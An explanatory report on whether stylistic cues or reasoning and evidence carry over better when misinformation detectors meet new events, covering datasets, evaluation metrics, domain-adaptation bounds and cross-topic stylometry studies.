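# Do linguistic features of misinformation transfer to new events, or do logic, causality and factual evidence transfer better?

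## The question and the terms it uses

Misinformation detection is the use of computers to decide whether a post, claim or article is false. Most detectors are classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples people have labelled, for instance as "true" or "false", and then label new texts. Labelling is slow because a professional fact-checker can need several hours or days for one claim, as Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*. In this report, an event is something that happens in the news, together with the posts and articles about it. When a new event such as a siege or an epidemic begins, a platform may have thousands of labelled posts about earlier events and none about this one, so its detector has to rely on what it learned from the earlier ones.

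*MetaDetector* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with 800 tweets about COVID-19 and 800 about the Germanwings crash of March 2015, in which a co-pilot deliberately flew a passenger plane into the French Alps. The two sets share few keywords. "Coronavirus" and "vaccine" appear in the first set, and "Germanwings" and "Airbus" appear in the second. The researchers also used BERT, a language model, to turn each tweet into a list of 768 numbers that reflect its wording and meaning. The tweets formed two separate clusters when plotted in two dimensions. The sets looked alike in emotional tone, since most tweets in both were neutral or slightly positive.

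This comparison shows that people write about different things during different events, but it does not separate true tweets from false ones. False tweets about a virus might still be worded like false tweets about a plane crash, and a tone that is equally common in both events might not help identify false tweets in either.

Ding and colleagues then divided the content of posts into two parts. One part is specific to a single event, such as its causes and the people involved. The other can recur across events, such as peculiar emotional words, psychological signals and the stances users take. They used "meta-knowledge" to mean the shared features that help detection on a new event, and built a detector, MetaDetector, to extract them. In their closing paragraph, they acknowledged that the features it transferred were linguistic and added that the transferability of the "logic, causality,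 and factual evidence underlying different events is also worth exploring".

That remark proposes future work. Ding and colleagues ran no experiment on it, did not define logic, causality or evidence, and did not predict that these would transfer better than language. That stronger idea is still a natural one, because a lie about a flood and a lie about a bank may share no vocabulary, yet both conflict with the facts. Whether this makes facts the better basis for a detector depends on what "transfer" requires. A signal transfers if it keeps its predictive power on events or topics absent from the labelled training data.

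### One post, two kinds of signal

Suppose a dam bursts above a town and a user writes: "BREAKING!!! Three people sick after the flood, so the WHOLE town's water is POISONED. Police have closed every bridge!!!"

A style-based signal is a clue to falsity taken from how a text is worded. In the flood post, the obvious candidates are the capitals, the six exclamation marks and the alarming vocabulary. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs*, sort such features into stylistic ones (swear words, superlatives, negative sentiment), measures of complexity (how varied or redundant the vocabulary is) and psychological ones, which count words associated with particular mental processes. The theoretical reason to expect these features to help is the Undeutsch hypothesis from forensic psychology, which holds that a statement drawn from real experience differs in style and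 quality from an invented one. Zhou, Jain and colleagues (2019) built the detector in *Fake News Early Detection* on this hypothesis. Using a style-based signal requires data on how often similar wording went with falsehood in the past, but no information about the dam.

A reasoning-based signal is a clue taken from whether a claim follows, has a sound causal story, or agrees with outside evidence. The flood post gives each of these something to work on:

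- Logic: three sick people do not establish that a whole town's water is poisoned. A reader can notice the gap without having heard of the town, although the conclusion could still turn out to be true.
- Causality: floods can contaminate drinking water, so the story is not absurd. For it to hold here, the three people must have drunk the water, and must have fallen ill afterwards. General knowledge supplies the mechanism but not these particulars.
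- Factual evidence: only a police notice, a traffic report or something similar can settle whether the bridges are closed.

Guo and colleagues observe that most fact-checking systems assume access to a trusted source, such as an encyclopedia or search engine results. Evidence is then whatever a system can retrieve from that source, and a claim counts as true to the extent that it coheres with the evidence. Zhou and colleagues describe one version in which a program reduces sentences to triples of subject, predicate and object and compares them with a large database of triples. They point out that the database would have to be up to date to check news.

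A calmer author could rewrite the post as "Three residents have fallen ill since the flood, which indicates contamination of the municipal supply. Police have closed all bridges." This version drops the capitals and exclamation marks, but its claims are no better supported. Guo and colleagues make a general form of this common objection to style-based detection. They argue that a system that relies on surface patterns and ignores the state of the world will miss well-presented misinformation. Such a system could also make the opposite error and flag a true post, such as one typed in capitals by a frightened resident about a bridge that really is closed.

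Reasoning does not necessarily work better than wording on a new event, because a method needs both a rule that still holds there and the information to apply it in time. The rule "a claim that the police contradict is probably false" holds for a flood as well as for a siege, but it cannot be applied in the first hour if the police have published nothing. A rule about wording can be applied as soon as a post appears, but it may not hold for the new event. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, note that manual checking typically requires context that does not yet exist while news is emerging.

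### Testing on an event left out of training

To test whether a detector transfers to new events, researchers train it on labelled posts about several events and test it on an event left out of training. Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter (2016), in *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media*, did this with tweets about five breaking news stories, leaving out each story in turn. If researchers instead split all the posts at random, posts about the same event end up in both the training and test sets, and the detector can rely on names and phrases that won't help with new events.

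Some tests of transfer are less strict. Ding and colleagues trained a detector on one event and tested it on another, but they also gave it unlabelled posts from the target event during training. This resembles detection partway through an event more than detection in its first minutes.

Accuracy is the share of posts that a detector labels correctly. If 80 of 100 posts about a new event are true and 20 are false, a program that labels every post "true" reaches 80% accuracy without detecting any false posts. The accuracy reached by always giving the more common label is called the majority baseline. A detector that catches 12 of the 20 false posts and wrongly flags 12 of the 80 true ones also reaches 80%, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish it from the program that detects nothing.

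The F1 score, computed for one class at a time, distinguishes the two programs. For the false class, the detector's precision is 12/24 = 0.50, the share of flagged posts that were false, and its recall is 12/20 = 0.60, the share of false posts that it flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.55. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

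| | Accuracy | F1, false posts | F1, true posts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "true" | 80% | 0 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Detector | 80% | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Baselines vary a good deal between real events. In the tweets that Zubiaga and colleagues collected, the more common label accounts for 78% of those about the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and 57% of those about the Sydney siege. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be worse than always guessing the more common label for Charlie Hebdo, but better than doing so for the Sydney siege. Macro F1 reduces this problem, but it still depends on how common each class is, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is less sensitive to class proportions. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 only for perfect classification.

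### Where the labels come from

A handful of datasets recur throughout this literature, and "false" does not mean the same thing in all of them.

- PHEME holds tweets about breaking news, at first five events and later nine. Journalists marked each tweet as a rumour or not, and Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018), in *All-in-one*, released the larger version, in which every rumour also carries a journalist's verdict of true, false or unverified.
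- Weibo is the name of two overlapping collections from the Chinese platform. In one, according to *An Event Correlation Filtering Method for Fake News Detection* (2020), the fake posts come from Weibo's official rumour-debunking system, where a committee of trusted users rules on reports, and the real ones from the Xinhua News Agency. The other, as *CED* (2018) describes the method, takes rumours from the platform's community management centre and non-rumours from posts that the centre did not list.
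- PolitiFact, one half of the FakeNewsNet repository, contains political news that journalists and experts at the fact-checking site of that name had judged. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *FakeNewsNet*, counted 432 fake articles and 624 real ones.
- GossipCop, the other half, covers celebrity news. An article is fake if the site GossipCop rated the story below 5 out of 10, and real if it appeared on the entertainment site E! Online (5,323 fake, 16,817 real).
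- Snopes consists of short claims with the verdicts of the fact-checking site Snopes. In the version that Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) used in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, 64.3% of 5,069 claims are plainly false. They paired it with 13,581 claims from the PolitiFact site, a different set from the FakeNewsNet articles despite the name.

The PHEME labels matter most for the 2021 suggestion. Zubiaga and colleagues use "rumour" to mean a report that nobody has verified when it is posted, and which may well prove true. Ding and colleagues list 458, 284 and 522 "fake" tweets for their three Twitter events, which are exactly PHEME's numbers of rumours. According to the journalists' verdicts that Kochkina and colleagues published, only 210 of these 1,264 rumours were false, while 585 were true and 469 stayed unverified. For the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, 8 of 284 were false.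 The Twitter experiments therefore measured how well a detector finds unconfirmed reports in a new event. A detector that relies on wording may do this well, since people often write "reportedly" when they pass on something unconfirmed, and still be poor at telling false reports from true ones.

PHEME also leaves out posts that few people shared, so every test on it uses posts that had already spread. *ISBC* (2026), a study of text representations that still uses the dataset, gives the threshold as 100 retweets for four of the original events and 25 for the Germanwings crash.

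GossipCop and the Xinhua-based Weibo set have a different weakness. In each, the real items come from one professional outlet and the fake items from elsewhere, so a detector can score well by recognising the outlet's prose. Verhoeven and colleagues warn of this risk in datasets with few publishers. A feature like this is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on whether the claim is true. This type of shortcut could even pass a cross-event test, because an outlet such as E! Online keeps the same house style across events.

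### New event, new topic, new dataset, later date

Researchers use all four to test generalisation, often under one name, but some are harder tests than others. A topic is a broad subject area, such as politics or celebrity news, that contains many events; many papers call it a domain. Verhoeven and colleagues distinguish events from topics by duration, since an event is confined to a definite, narrow span of time while a topic stays fairly stable over a long period. The Weibo "events" in the 2021 experiments don't fit this distinction well. Apart from the COVID-19 posts, Ding and colleagues obtained them by grouping similar posts from existing collections, so each is a cluster of related texts that may not correspond to a single real-world event.

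Verhoeven and colleagues also compared the different kinds of change on 4.2 million news articles published between 2017 and 2022. They fine-tuned the same language model for each test and changed only which articles they held back. The scores are Matthews correlations.

| What the training data lacked | Familiar data | Held-back data |
|---|---|---|
| One event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
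| The least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| All years but one | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The model's performance did not drop on the new event. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about everything else. This is encouraging for the transfer of stylistic features, but the result has limits. The labels rate the reliability of whole publishers, not the truth of individual articles, and a wave of anonymous posts would not come from established publishers. The test also did not measure transfer to a later period, because the training articles came from all six years and excluded only those that mentioned COVID-19.

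Moving a classifier to a new dataset changes several things. When Hansen and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the text of Snopes claims alone, its macro F1 was 0.31 on other Snopes claims and 0.21 on PolitiFact claims. Differences in wording may explain some of that drop. But the two sites also grade claims differently, and the share of plainly false claims falls from 64% in the Snopes data to 30% in the PolitiFact data.

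All such differences between training and test data are called distribution shift. The texts can differ, as with the COVID-19 and Germanwings tweets, which form separate clusters. The share of each label can differ, as in PHEME, where rumours make up 22% of the Charlie Hebdo tweets and 53% of those about the 2014 shooting in Ottawa. The relation between text and label can also differ, as when capital letters accompany hoaxes during one event and eyewitness reports during the next. A detector's rule may still hold when the words are unfamiliar or the share of false posts changes, but it becomes wrong when the relation between text and label changes.

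## What theory predicts about which signals carry over

### Three kinds of shift

In machine-learning theory, covariate shift is a distribution shift in which only the mix of texts changes. A post with given wording is still as likely to be false in the new event as in the old one.

In label shift, the share of false posts changes, but the way false and true posts are written does not. The change can be large. *Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists nine topics in a Weibo collection, with fake posts making up 27% of the finance items and 76% of the disaster items. In the Weibo clusters that Ding and colleagues used as events, the share is 34% in the first and 75% in the second. Suppose that sensational wording appears in 70% of false posts and 20% of true ones in both clusters. A sensational post then has a 64% chance of being false in the first cluster and a 91% chance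 in the second. The wording separates false posts from true ones equally well in both, but a detector tuned to the first cluster would underestimate how likely a sensational post is to be false in the second.

The third kind, which theorists call conditional shift, is a change in what a cue means. The cue becomes more or less common among false posts or among true posts. *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that on Weibo, 3% of the 29 items from 2010–2017 that named Donald Trump were fake, compared with 67% of the 144 from 2018. Label shift can't explain this rise, because the overall share of fake items fell from 25% to 20%. This example involves a name, though, and Zhu and colleagues expect writing style and emotion to generalise better than names do.

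### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. One rule flags posts with sensational wording. In event A, it catches 70% of false posts and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. Event B frightens everybody, so the rule flags 60% of both false and true posts. A second rule flags a post if a trusted source contradicts it. Where sources cover every post, this rule catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of true ones in both events.

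Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false posts that a rule flags and the share of true posts that it doesn't. Random guessing gives 50% on average.

| Rule | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational wording, event A | 70% | 20% | 75% |
| Sensational wording, event B | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Contradicted, sources cover all posts | 80% | 5% | 87.5% |
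| Contradicted, sources cover half the posts | 40% | 2.5% | 68.75% |

The last row assumes that the rule passes every post the sources don't cover, and that the sources cover true and false posts equally. Balanced accuracy is then 50 + 37.5 × coverage, where coverage runs from 0 to 1. The evidence rule therefore beats the wording rule in event A only if sources cover more than two thirds of the posts, but in event B it does so with any coverage at all. Which signal works better on a new event depends on how much the meaning of the wording has changed and how much the sources have published, which are largely unrelated.

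### A bound on the error in a new event

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general limit on how badly a classifier can do after a move. Call the old event the source and the new one the target, and let H be the set of classifiers that the learning method can choose from. For every classifier h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

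The full statement has a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled posts grows.

The source error is the share of posts in the old event that h misclassifies, which can be estimated from labelled data. The divergence d measures how much the two sets of posts differ for the classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some share of the old posts and some share of the new posts, and d is twice the largest gap between those shares across all pairs. Estimating d requires posts from both events but no labels. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of old-event and new-event error that any single classifier in H can reach.

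To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ, the sum of its errors on the two events. On the new event, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d higher than on the old event, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on the new event is therefore at most its error on the old event plus λ plus ½d.

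For style, λ is the main concern. Suppose half the posts in each invented event are false and a detector can see only whether a post is sensational. The best single rule is to flag sensational posts, which is wrong on 25% of posts in A and 50% in B, so λ, the sum of the two, is 75 points. For the contradiction rule, λ is 25 points with full coverage and 62.5 with half coverage in both events. Neither more labelled posts about old events nor more unlabelled posts about the new one can reduce λ. Nobody can measure it in time either, because that requires labels from the target, as *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out.

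Ben-David and colleagues expected the difference between the two labelling rules to be small in practice. They gave examples such as identifying parts of speech and telling positive reviews from negative ones, tasks they thought largely stable because they depend on general properties of language. It is much less clear that detecting falsehood is similarly stable.

The bound is an upper limit on error, and often a loose one. Sensational posts make up 45% of event A and 60% of event B, so ½d is 15 points for the wording rule, and the bound is 25 + 15 + 75 = 115%. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is uninformative here. The actual error in B is 50%. A large λ is a reason to doubt that a signal will transfer, but it does not prove that a particular detector will fail.

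### Why making events look alike can fail

A popular way to shrink the middle term is to have the detector learn features whose distribution is the same in both events. This usually involves adversarial training, in which one part of the program is trained to tell the events apart and another is trained to prevent it. Ding and colleagues say these methods suit cases where the texts differ but the relation between text and label stays the same. They also observe that the training in an earlier detector, EANN, brings the overall distributions closer but does not fully align that relation.

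Even if the method succeeds completely, it can cause errors when the share of false posts differs between events. In the first Weibo cluster 34% of posts are false, and in the second 75% are. If the features have identical distributions in both clusters, any rule based on them must flag the same share of posts in each. A rule that flags 50% wrongly flags at least 16% of all posts in the first cluster and misses at least 25% in the second. Flagging a different share can reduce the errors in one cluster, but the two error rates always add up to at least 41 percentage points, the gap between 34% and 75%.

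Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* as a theorem about fairness, for classifiers that must give a positive answer at the same rate to two groups of people. At least one of the two error rates must therefore be at least half the gap, which here is over 20 points. The bound is weaker when the rates match only partly. If the share of posts the detector flags is 10 points higher in the second cluster than in the first, the two error rates must add up to at least 31 points.

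A related result by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, deals directly with the distribution of features:

source error + target error ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label shares of the two events, and d_Z is the same distance between their features. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap, and the result applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. With perfectly matched features and label shares of 34% and 75%, it guarantees only that the combined error is at least about 6 points. The 41-point argument is much stronger in that case, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest. They also trained adversarial models on three collections of digit images with different label shares. Accuracy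 on the new collection rose in the first few iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the old one kept improving.

Matching feature distributions across events can do harm even when the events have equal shares of false posts. Zhao and colleagues constructed a numerical example of this, in which matching does as much harm as possible. To restate it for posts, suppose half the posts in each event are false and half are sensational. In the first event the sensational posts are the false ones, and in the second they are the true ones. The feature "sensational" has the same distribution in both events, but any rule based on it that is always right in one is always wrong in the other. In the original example, a single classifier could label both datasets perfectly until matching removed the information about which dataset each item came from.

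The same arithmetic applies to evidence. With the invented rates of 80% and 5%, trusted sources would contradict about 31% of posts in the first Weibo cluster and 61% in the second. A good signal of falsehood should be more common where more posts are false, and a method that forces it to be equally common will damage it. Calling a feature "shared between events" is therefore ambiguous. For transfer, the feature's rate among false posts should be the same in both events, and so should its rate among true posts, but its overall frequency may differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align the overall distributions "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ.

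### What wording depends on

The general argument against relying on style is that wording reflects who is writing, in what genre and for what purpose. All of these can change from one event to the next, and whether a claim is true is a separate matter. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) emphasise the distinction between deception and falsehood. Someone who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth, but writes that the Earth goes round the Sun to seem educated, is deceiving the reader with a true sentence. A resident who passes on a false rumour about poisoned water in good faith is not deceiving anyone.

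Most psychological theories of verbal deception start from the writer's situation. According to one, lying takes mental effort, so liars use simpler sentences. According to another, invented memories contain fewer sights, sounds, places and times than real ones. A third predicts that liars avoid details others could check. A frightened resident who repeats a false rumour believing it doesn't feel the strain of lying, though a second-hand report may well lack detail. Style could therefore detect some false posts for good reasons and fail entirely on others, and the mixture will differ between events.

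The cues also depend on setting and culture. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) lists the type of text, the medium and the strength of the deceiver's motive among the factors that change how important the cues are. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (2018) summarises a meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues of 79 cues from 44 studies, in which effect sizes varied greatly with context and one significant cue reversed direction. In work that Velutharambath and colleagues review, liars used fewer first-person pronouns in individualistic cultures and more in collectivistic ones.

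There is also a reasonable case that linguistic features transfer. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, attribute the most common cues to deceivers' desire to persuade and their frequent lack of first-hand knowledge of what they describe. This would make their texts emotional, emphatic, short on detail and impersonal. Neither tendency depends on the event. The argument can also apply to people who want attention, whether or not they are lying. An account that earns money from clicks has the same reason to write an alarming post about a flood as about a siege. If similar people spread falsehoods for similar reasons each time, the wording of false posts may be quite stable across events, as the wording of established publishers seems to have been when the pandemic began.

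In event B, the wording of false posts barely changed, but the rule failed because true posts became sensational too. A linguistic sign of deception therefore transfers only if it persists in false posts and honest writers continue to write differently.

Gröndahl and Asokan concluded that there is no evidence of a stylistic trace of deception that holds regardless of subject matter. The same two tendencies can affect pronoun use in opposite ways. A deceiver may write "I saw it" to gain credibility, or avoid the first person because they have nothing to report. In Gröndahl and Asokan's survey, five studies associated deception with more first-person pronouns and four with fewer. *UNIDECOR* (2023), a comparison of deception datasets, found no linguistic cue that was consistent across them, and suggests that differences in the goal and stakes of the lies may explain this.

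Velutharambath and colleagues tried to isolate the linguistic signs of deception. They asked people to argue for given statements and to report what they believed. A text counted as deceptive if it contradicted its writer's belief, regardless of whether it was factually true. The usual cues had negligible correlations with deception, and the classifiers, including large language models, performed close to chance. This is strong evidence against a universal linguistic sign of lying. The study is less informative about attention-seeking, because the participants had no audience to attract and little at stake.

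### What contradiction depends on

Evidence should transfer to new events because contradiction is a relation between a claim and the world. If a source is right and a claim contradicts it, the claim is false whatever its author, genre or event, so the meaning of the cue is fixed in the sense used above.

Logic and causality are less certain to transfer. A badly argued conclusion can still be true, so bad reasoning is only statistically linked to falsehood, as exclamation marks are, and the link can change for the same reasons. In a fast-moving emergency, many people will jump to conclusions that turn out to be correct. Judging whether a causal claim is plausible also depends on what is known about the mechanism, and very little may be known when a new disease appears.

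Even for contradiction, coverage is a problem. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examined how fact-checkers had refuted 75 false or mostly false claims. Only 20 of the refutations (27%) used evidence that directly contradicted the claim. With that coverage, the invented evidence rule would reach a balanced accuracy of only 60%. One claim was that making the COVID-19 vaccine could kill half a million sharks. No reputable source had reason to deny this beforehand, so the fact-checkers had to discover that the claim assumed the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and show that this assumption was false.

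The fact-checkers refuted 35 of the 75 claims by attacking the reasoning behind them, which lends some support to the idea that logic and causality are useful. But they first had to establish what the claimant had relied on, and the wording of a claim often doesn't reveal it.

Coverage also changes with time. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write claims about 737 news events and asked people to judge whether the evidence published by a given day could settle them. Three days before the headline date, the evidence could refute 348 of 1,451 false claims, and by the headline date it could refute 1,390. The share of true claims it could confirm rose in nearly the same way. In the worked example, these levels of coverage correspond to balanced accuracies of 59% and 86%. But the events came from a feed of prominent world news, and the model was given the retrieved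 evidence when it wrote the claims, so coverage would probably be worse for a rumour in a small town.

A source and a claim must also refer to the same moment. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) describes how research on fact verification increasingly considers when each applies. If the police closed a bridge at noon and reopened it at five, the closure notice does not contradict an evening post that the bridge is open.

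A language model's background knowledge is also obsolete or missing for events after its training cutoff, according to *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026). Searching the web can fill the gap, but it complicates tests on past events. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) cites earlier work which found that search engines return pages from after the chosen date even with a date filter. In such a test, a detector may use evidence that nobody had at the time.

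Finally, a program has to learn from examples how to recognise a contradiction. Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, trained the language model RoBERTa to decide whether a passage supports a claim, refutes it or does neither, and then tested it on other datasets. Even with the best choice of training set, performance was about a fifth lower on average than after training on the target dataset. The loss depended on the kind of claim, the length of the evidence and the amount of training data. A model trained on 145,000 claims about Wikipedia sentences had a macro F1 of 0.22 on health claims, compared with 0.72 for a model trained on health claims. On scientific claims it scored 0.56, slightly better than a model trained on the 868 scientific examples available. In almost every dataset, RoBERTa did worst on refuted claims, which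 matter most for catching misinformation. RoBERTa is an old model, and current ones may recognise contradictions more reliably in unfamiliar material.

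## Linguistic cues compared and tested across topics

Whether a cue transfers depends on how much its meaning changes. Researchers have measured this mostly by comparing topics or whole datasets, and few have held out a single event. Two datasets usually differ in more ways than two events do, so a cue that fails across datasets could still work across events that similar people write about.

### How programs measure wording

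Horne and Adalı (2017), in *This Just In*, counted dozens of features in news articles, including parts of speech, punctuation, quotations, stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is"), and how deeply phrases nest inside a sentence. Three other measures are easy to work out by hand, for example on the 19-word post about the burst dam.

- Word categories: LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program with lists of words for categories such as anger, certainty and insight. A category's score is the share of a text's words that appear on its list. If a list of illness words contained "sick" and "poisoned", the post would score 2/19, or 10.5%. The program ignores context, so "nobody is sick" would count too.
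- Lexical diversity: the type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Only "the" occurs twice in the post, so its ratio is 18/19, or 0.95. Longer texts tend to have lower ratios because they repeat common words.
- Readability: the Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the school grade a reader needs as 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59. The post has three sentences and 26 syllables, which gives grade 3. The calmer version has 20 words, two sentences and 35 syllables, which gives grade 9.

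By this measure, readers need six more years of schooling to understand the calmer version, although it makes the same claims. The formula also depends heavily on where sentences end. If a program deleted the punctuation from a 700-word article and treated the text as one sentence, the article's grade would be above 270.

### Which cues point the same way

Horne and Adalı compared 75 real and 75 fake articles about US politics, then a second set of 36 real and 35 fake articles that drew heavy engagement on Facebook before the 2016 election. In both sets, the fake articles were shorter and had shorter words and fewer quotations. The titles differed even more. Fake titles were longer and had more proper nouns, more words in capitals and fewer stop words. One began "BREAKING BOMBSHELL: NYPD Blows Whistle on New Hillary Emails".

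On the larger set, a simple classifier reached 78% accuracy using four features of the title and 71% using four features of the body, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Horne and Adalı chose the features by comparing all the articles, including those they later used for testing. Their finding on lexical diversity is unclear. They describe fake articles as more repetitive, but their results table shows a higher type-token ratio for fake articles, which means less repetition. The fake articles were also shorter, which could raise the ratio by itself.

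According to Chen and Shu's survey, another early study, by Rashkin and colleagues (2017), found that misleading articles contained more exaggeration, swearing, superlatives, subjective language and adverbs such as "definitely". The survey also describes misleading tweets as longer than accurate ones, but the fake articles Horne and Adalı studied were shorter than the real ones.

Sensational headlines are a weaker sign of fake news in celebrity coverage, where real stories have them too. Castelo, Almeida and colleagues (2019), in *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages*, quote a headline from a real story that begins "Stop Right Now!" and announces a possible Spice Girls reunion. When they gave a classifier only the parts of speech in headlines, it labelled 81% of articles about the 2016 election correctly but only 58% of articles about celebrities.

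*Automatic Detection of Fake News* (Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces two datasets that allow a wider comparison. The researchers built the first from 240 real news excerpts on six topics, paying crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks) to write a false version of each in a journalistic style. The second contains 100 real and 100 fake celebrity stories from the web, paired so that both stories are about the same person. The table combines their results with Horne and Adalı's. A dash means the researchers did not report a difference.

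| Cue | US politics | Six topics, fakes by crowdworkers | Celebrity news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Fake shorter | Nearly equal | Fake shorter |
| Words of analysis or insight | More in real (one set of two) | More in real | More in real |
| Adverbs | More in fake (one set of two) | More in fake | – |
| Positive emotion | Stronger in real (one set of two) | More in fake | More in fake |
| Punctuation | Less in fake | More in fake | – |
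| Certainty and hedging | – | More certainty in fake | More hedging in real |

Words of analysis or insight are the most consistent cue. Positive emotion is linked to fake news in some comparisons and to real news in others. Punctuation seems to vary in the same way, but the results may not conflict, because Horne and Adalı counted punctuation marks per article, and their real articles were longer, while Pérez-Rosas and colleagues measured punctuation relative to length. Fake celebrity stories contained more words about seeing, hearing and feeling than real ones, although one of the psychological theories described earlier predicts fewer such details in invented accounts.

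Hedging is also an inconsistent cue. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) lists phrases such as "some experts believe" as typical of misinformation, but in the celebrity stories, tentative language was more common in the real articles. As with the PHEME rumours, hedging may be a better sign of how well confirmed a report is than of whether it is false.

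Other comparisons also find that cues differ between datasets. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) summarises a 2021 study in which Shrestha and Spezzano analysed three datasets. Fake political news contained more religious language, while psychological and emotional cues mattered more in gossip. *Capturing Pertinent Symbolic Features for Enhanced Content-Based Misinformation Detection* (Merenda and Gómez Pérez, 2023) tested which features had a statistically significant association with the label in nine datasets. The leading emotions for false claims in tweets about COVID-19 were anger, anxiety and worry. Only surprise and hatred were significant for PolitiFact articles. No emotion was significant for headlines about the 2016 election, where the strongest features included colons and exclamation marks. That dataset had only 170 headlines, so the test could easily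 have missed weaker associations.

### Partisan wording and false content

A linguistic cue can be stable without indicating falsehood. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) studied 1,627 articles that nine publishers had posted on Facebook over seven weekdays in September 2016. Three publishers were mainstream, three strongly left-wing and three strongly right-wing. BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked each article. The researchers measured style using short sequences of characters, stop words and parts of speech, as well as readability scores and a few other counts. In each test they held out one publisher of each orientation so that the classifier could not rely on a publisher's house style.

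The classifier separated strongly partisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for labelling every article partisan. Style learned from one political side also helped identify partisan articles from the other. A classifier trained without left-wing articles still recognised 74% of them as partisan, and one trained without right-wing articles recognised 66% of those. A comparison classifier that used the articles' words recognised 68% and 48%, respectively.

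Potthast and colleagues then tried to separate fake from real among only the partisan articles, counting an article as fake if it was mostly false or a mixture of true and false. Accuracy fell to 55%, below the 61% they would have got by calling every article real. The best F1 for fake articles was 0.46, below the 0.56 they would have got by calling every article fake. In this test the fake and real articles came from the same publishers, and style did not help to tell them apart.

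The two results are compatible because 97% of the fake articles in the collection came from partisan publishers. A program that identified partisan publishers perfectly would therefore catch 97% of the fake articles. But of the articles it flagged that made factual claims, only 39% would be fake, and the rest would be true articles with a strong political slant. Such a program might transfer well to a new event if the same kinds of publishers covered it, even though it did not detect falsehood itself.

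These articles all date from the same two weeks, and the researchers did not separate them by event, so the experiment tests transfer to new publishers. It does not show whether style would fail to separate true from false posts by ordinary users, whose wording varies more than that of a political website.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one of their datasets worked on the other. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the detector using all their features reached 74% accuracy on the crowdworker dataset and 73% on the celebrity dataset. Both datasets are balanced, so the majority baseline is 50%. When trained on the crowdworker dataset and tested on the celebrity dataset, the detector was 51% accurate and called nearly everything real. Its accuracy was 56% when trained on the celebrity dataset and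 tested on the crowdworker dataset.

Length may explain part of this failure. The crowdworker texts average about 135 words, while the celebrity articles average 399 words when fake and 709 when real. Some features are raw counts, such as the number of characters, so the detector was tested on values far outside the range in its training data. A detector that used only LIWC scores, which are mostly proportions, did better on the unfamiliar dataset, with 61% and 60%. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues think it more likely that different kinds of deception have different linguistic properties.

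The detector transferred much better when only the topic changed. When it was trained on five of the six topics in the crowdworker dataset and tested on the sixth, using all the features, its accuracy ranged from 75% to 85% and averaged 80%. An ordinary random split gave 74%, possibly because it often puts a real excerpt in the training data and the fake version in the test data, or the reverse. The two versions share many words but have opposite labels, which would mislead a detector that relies on vocabulary. Holding out a whole topic avoids this by keeping both versions in the same set.

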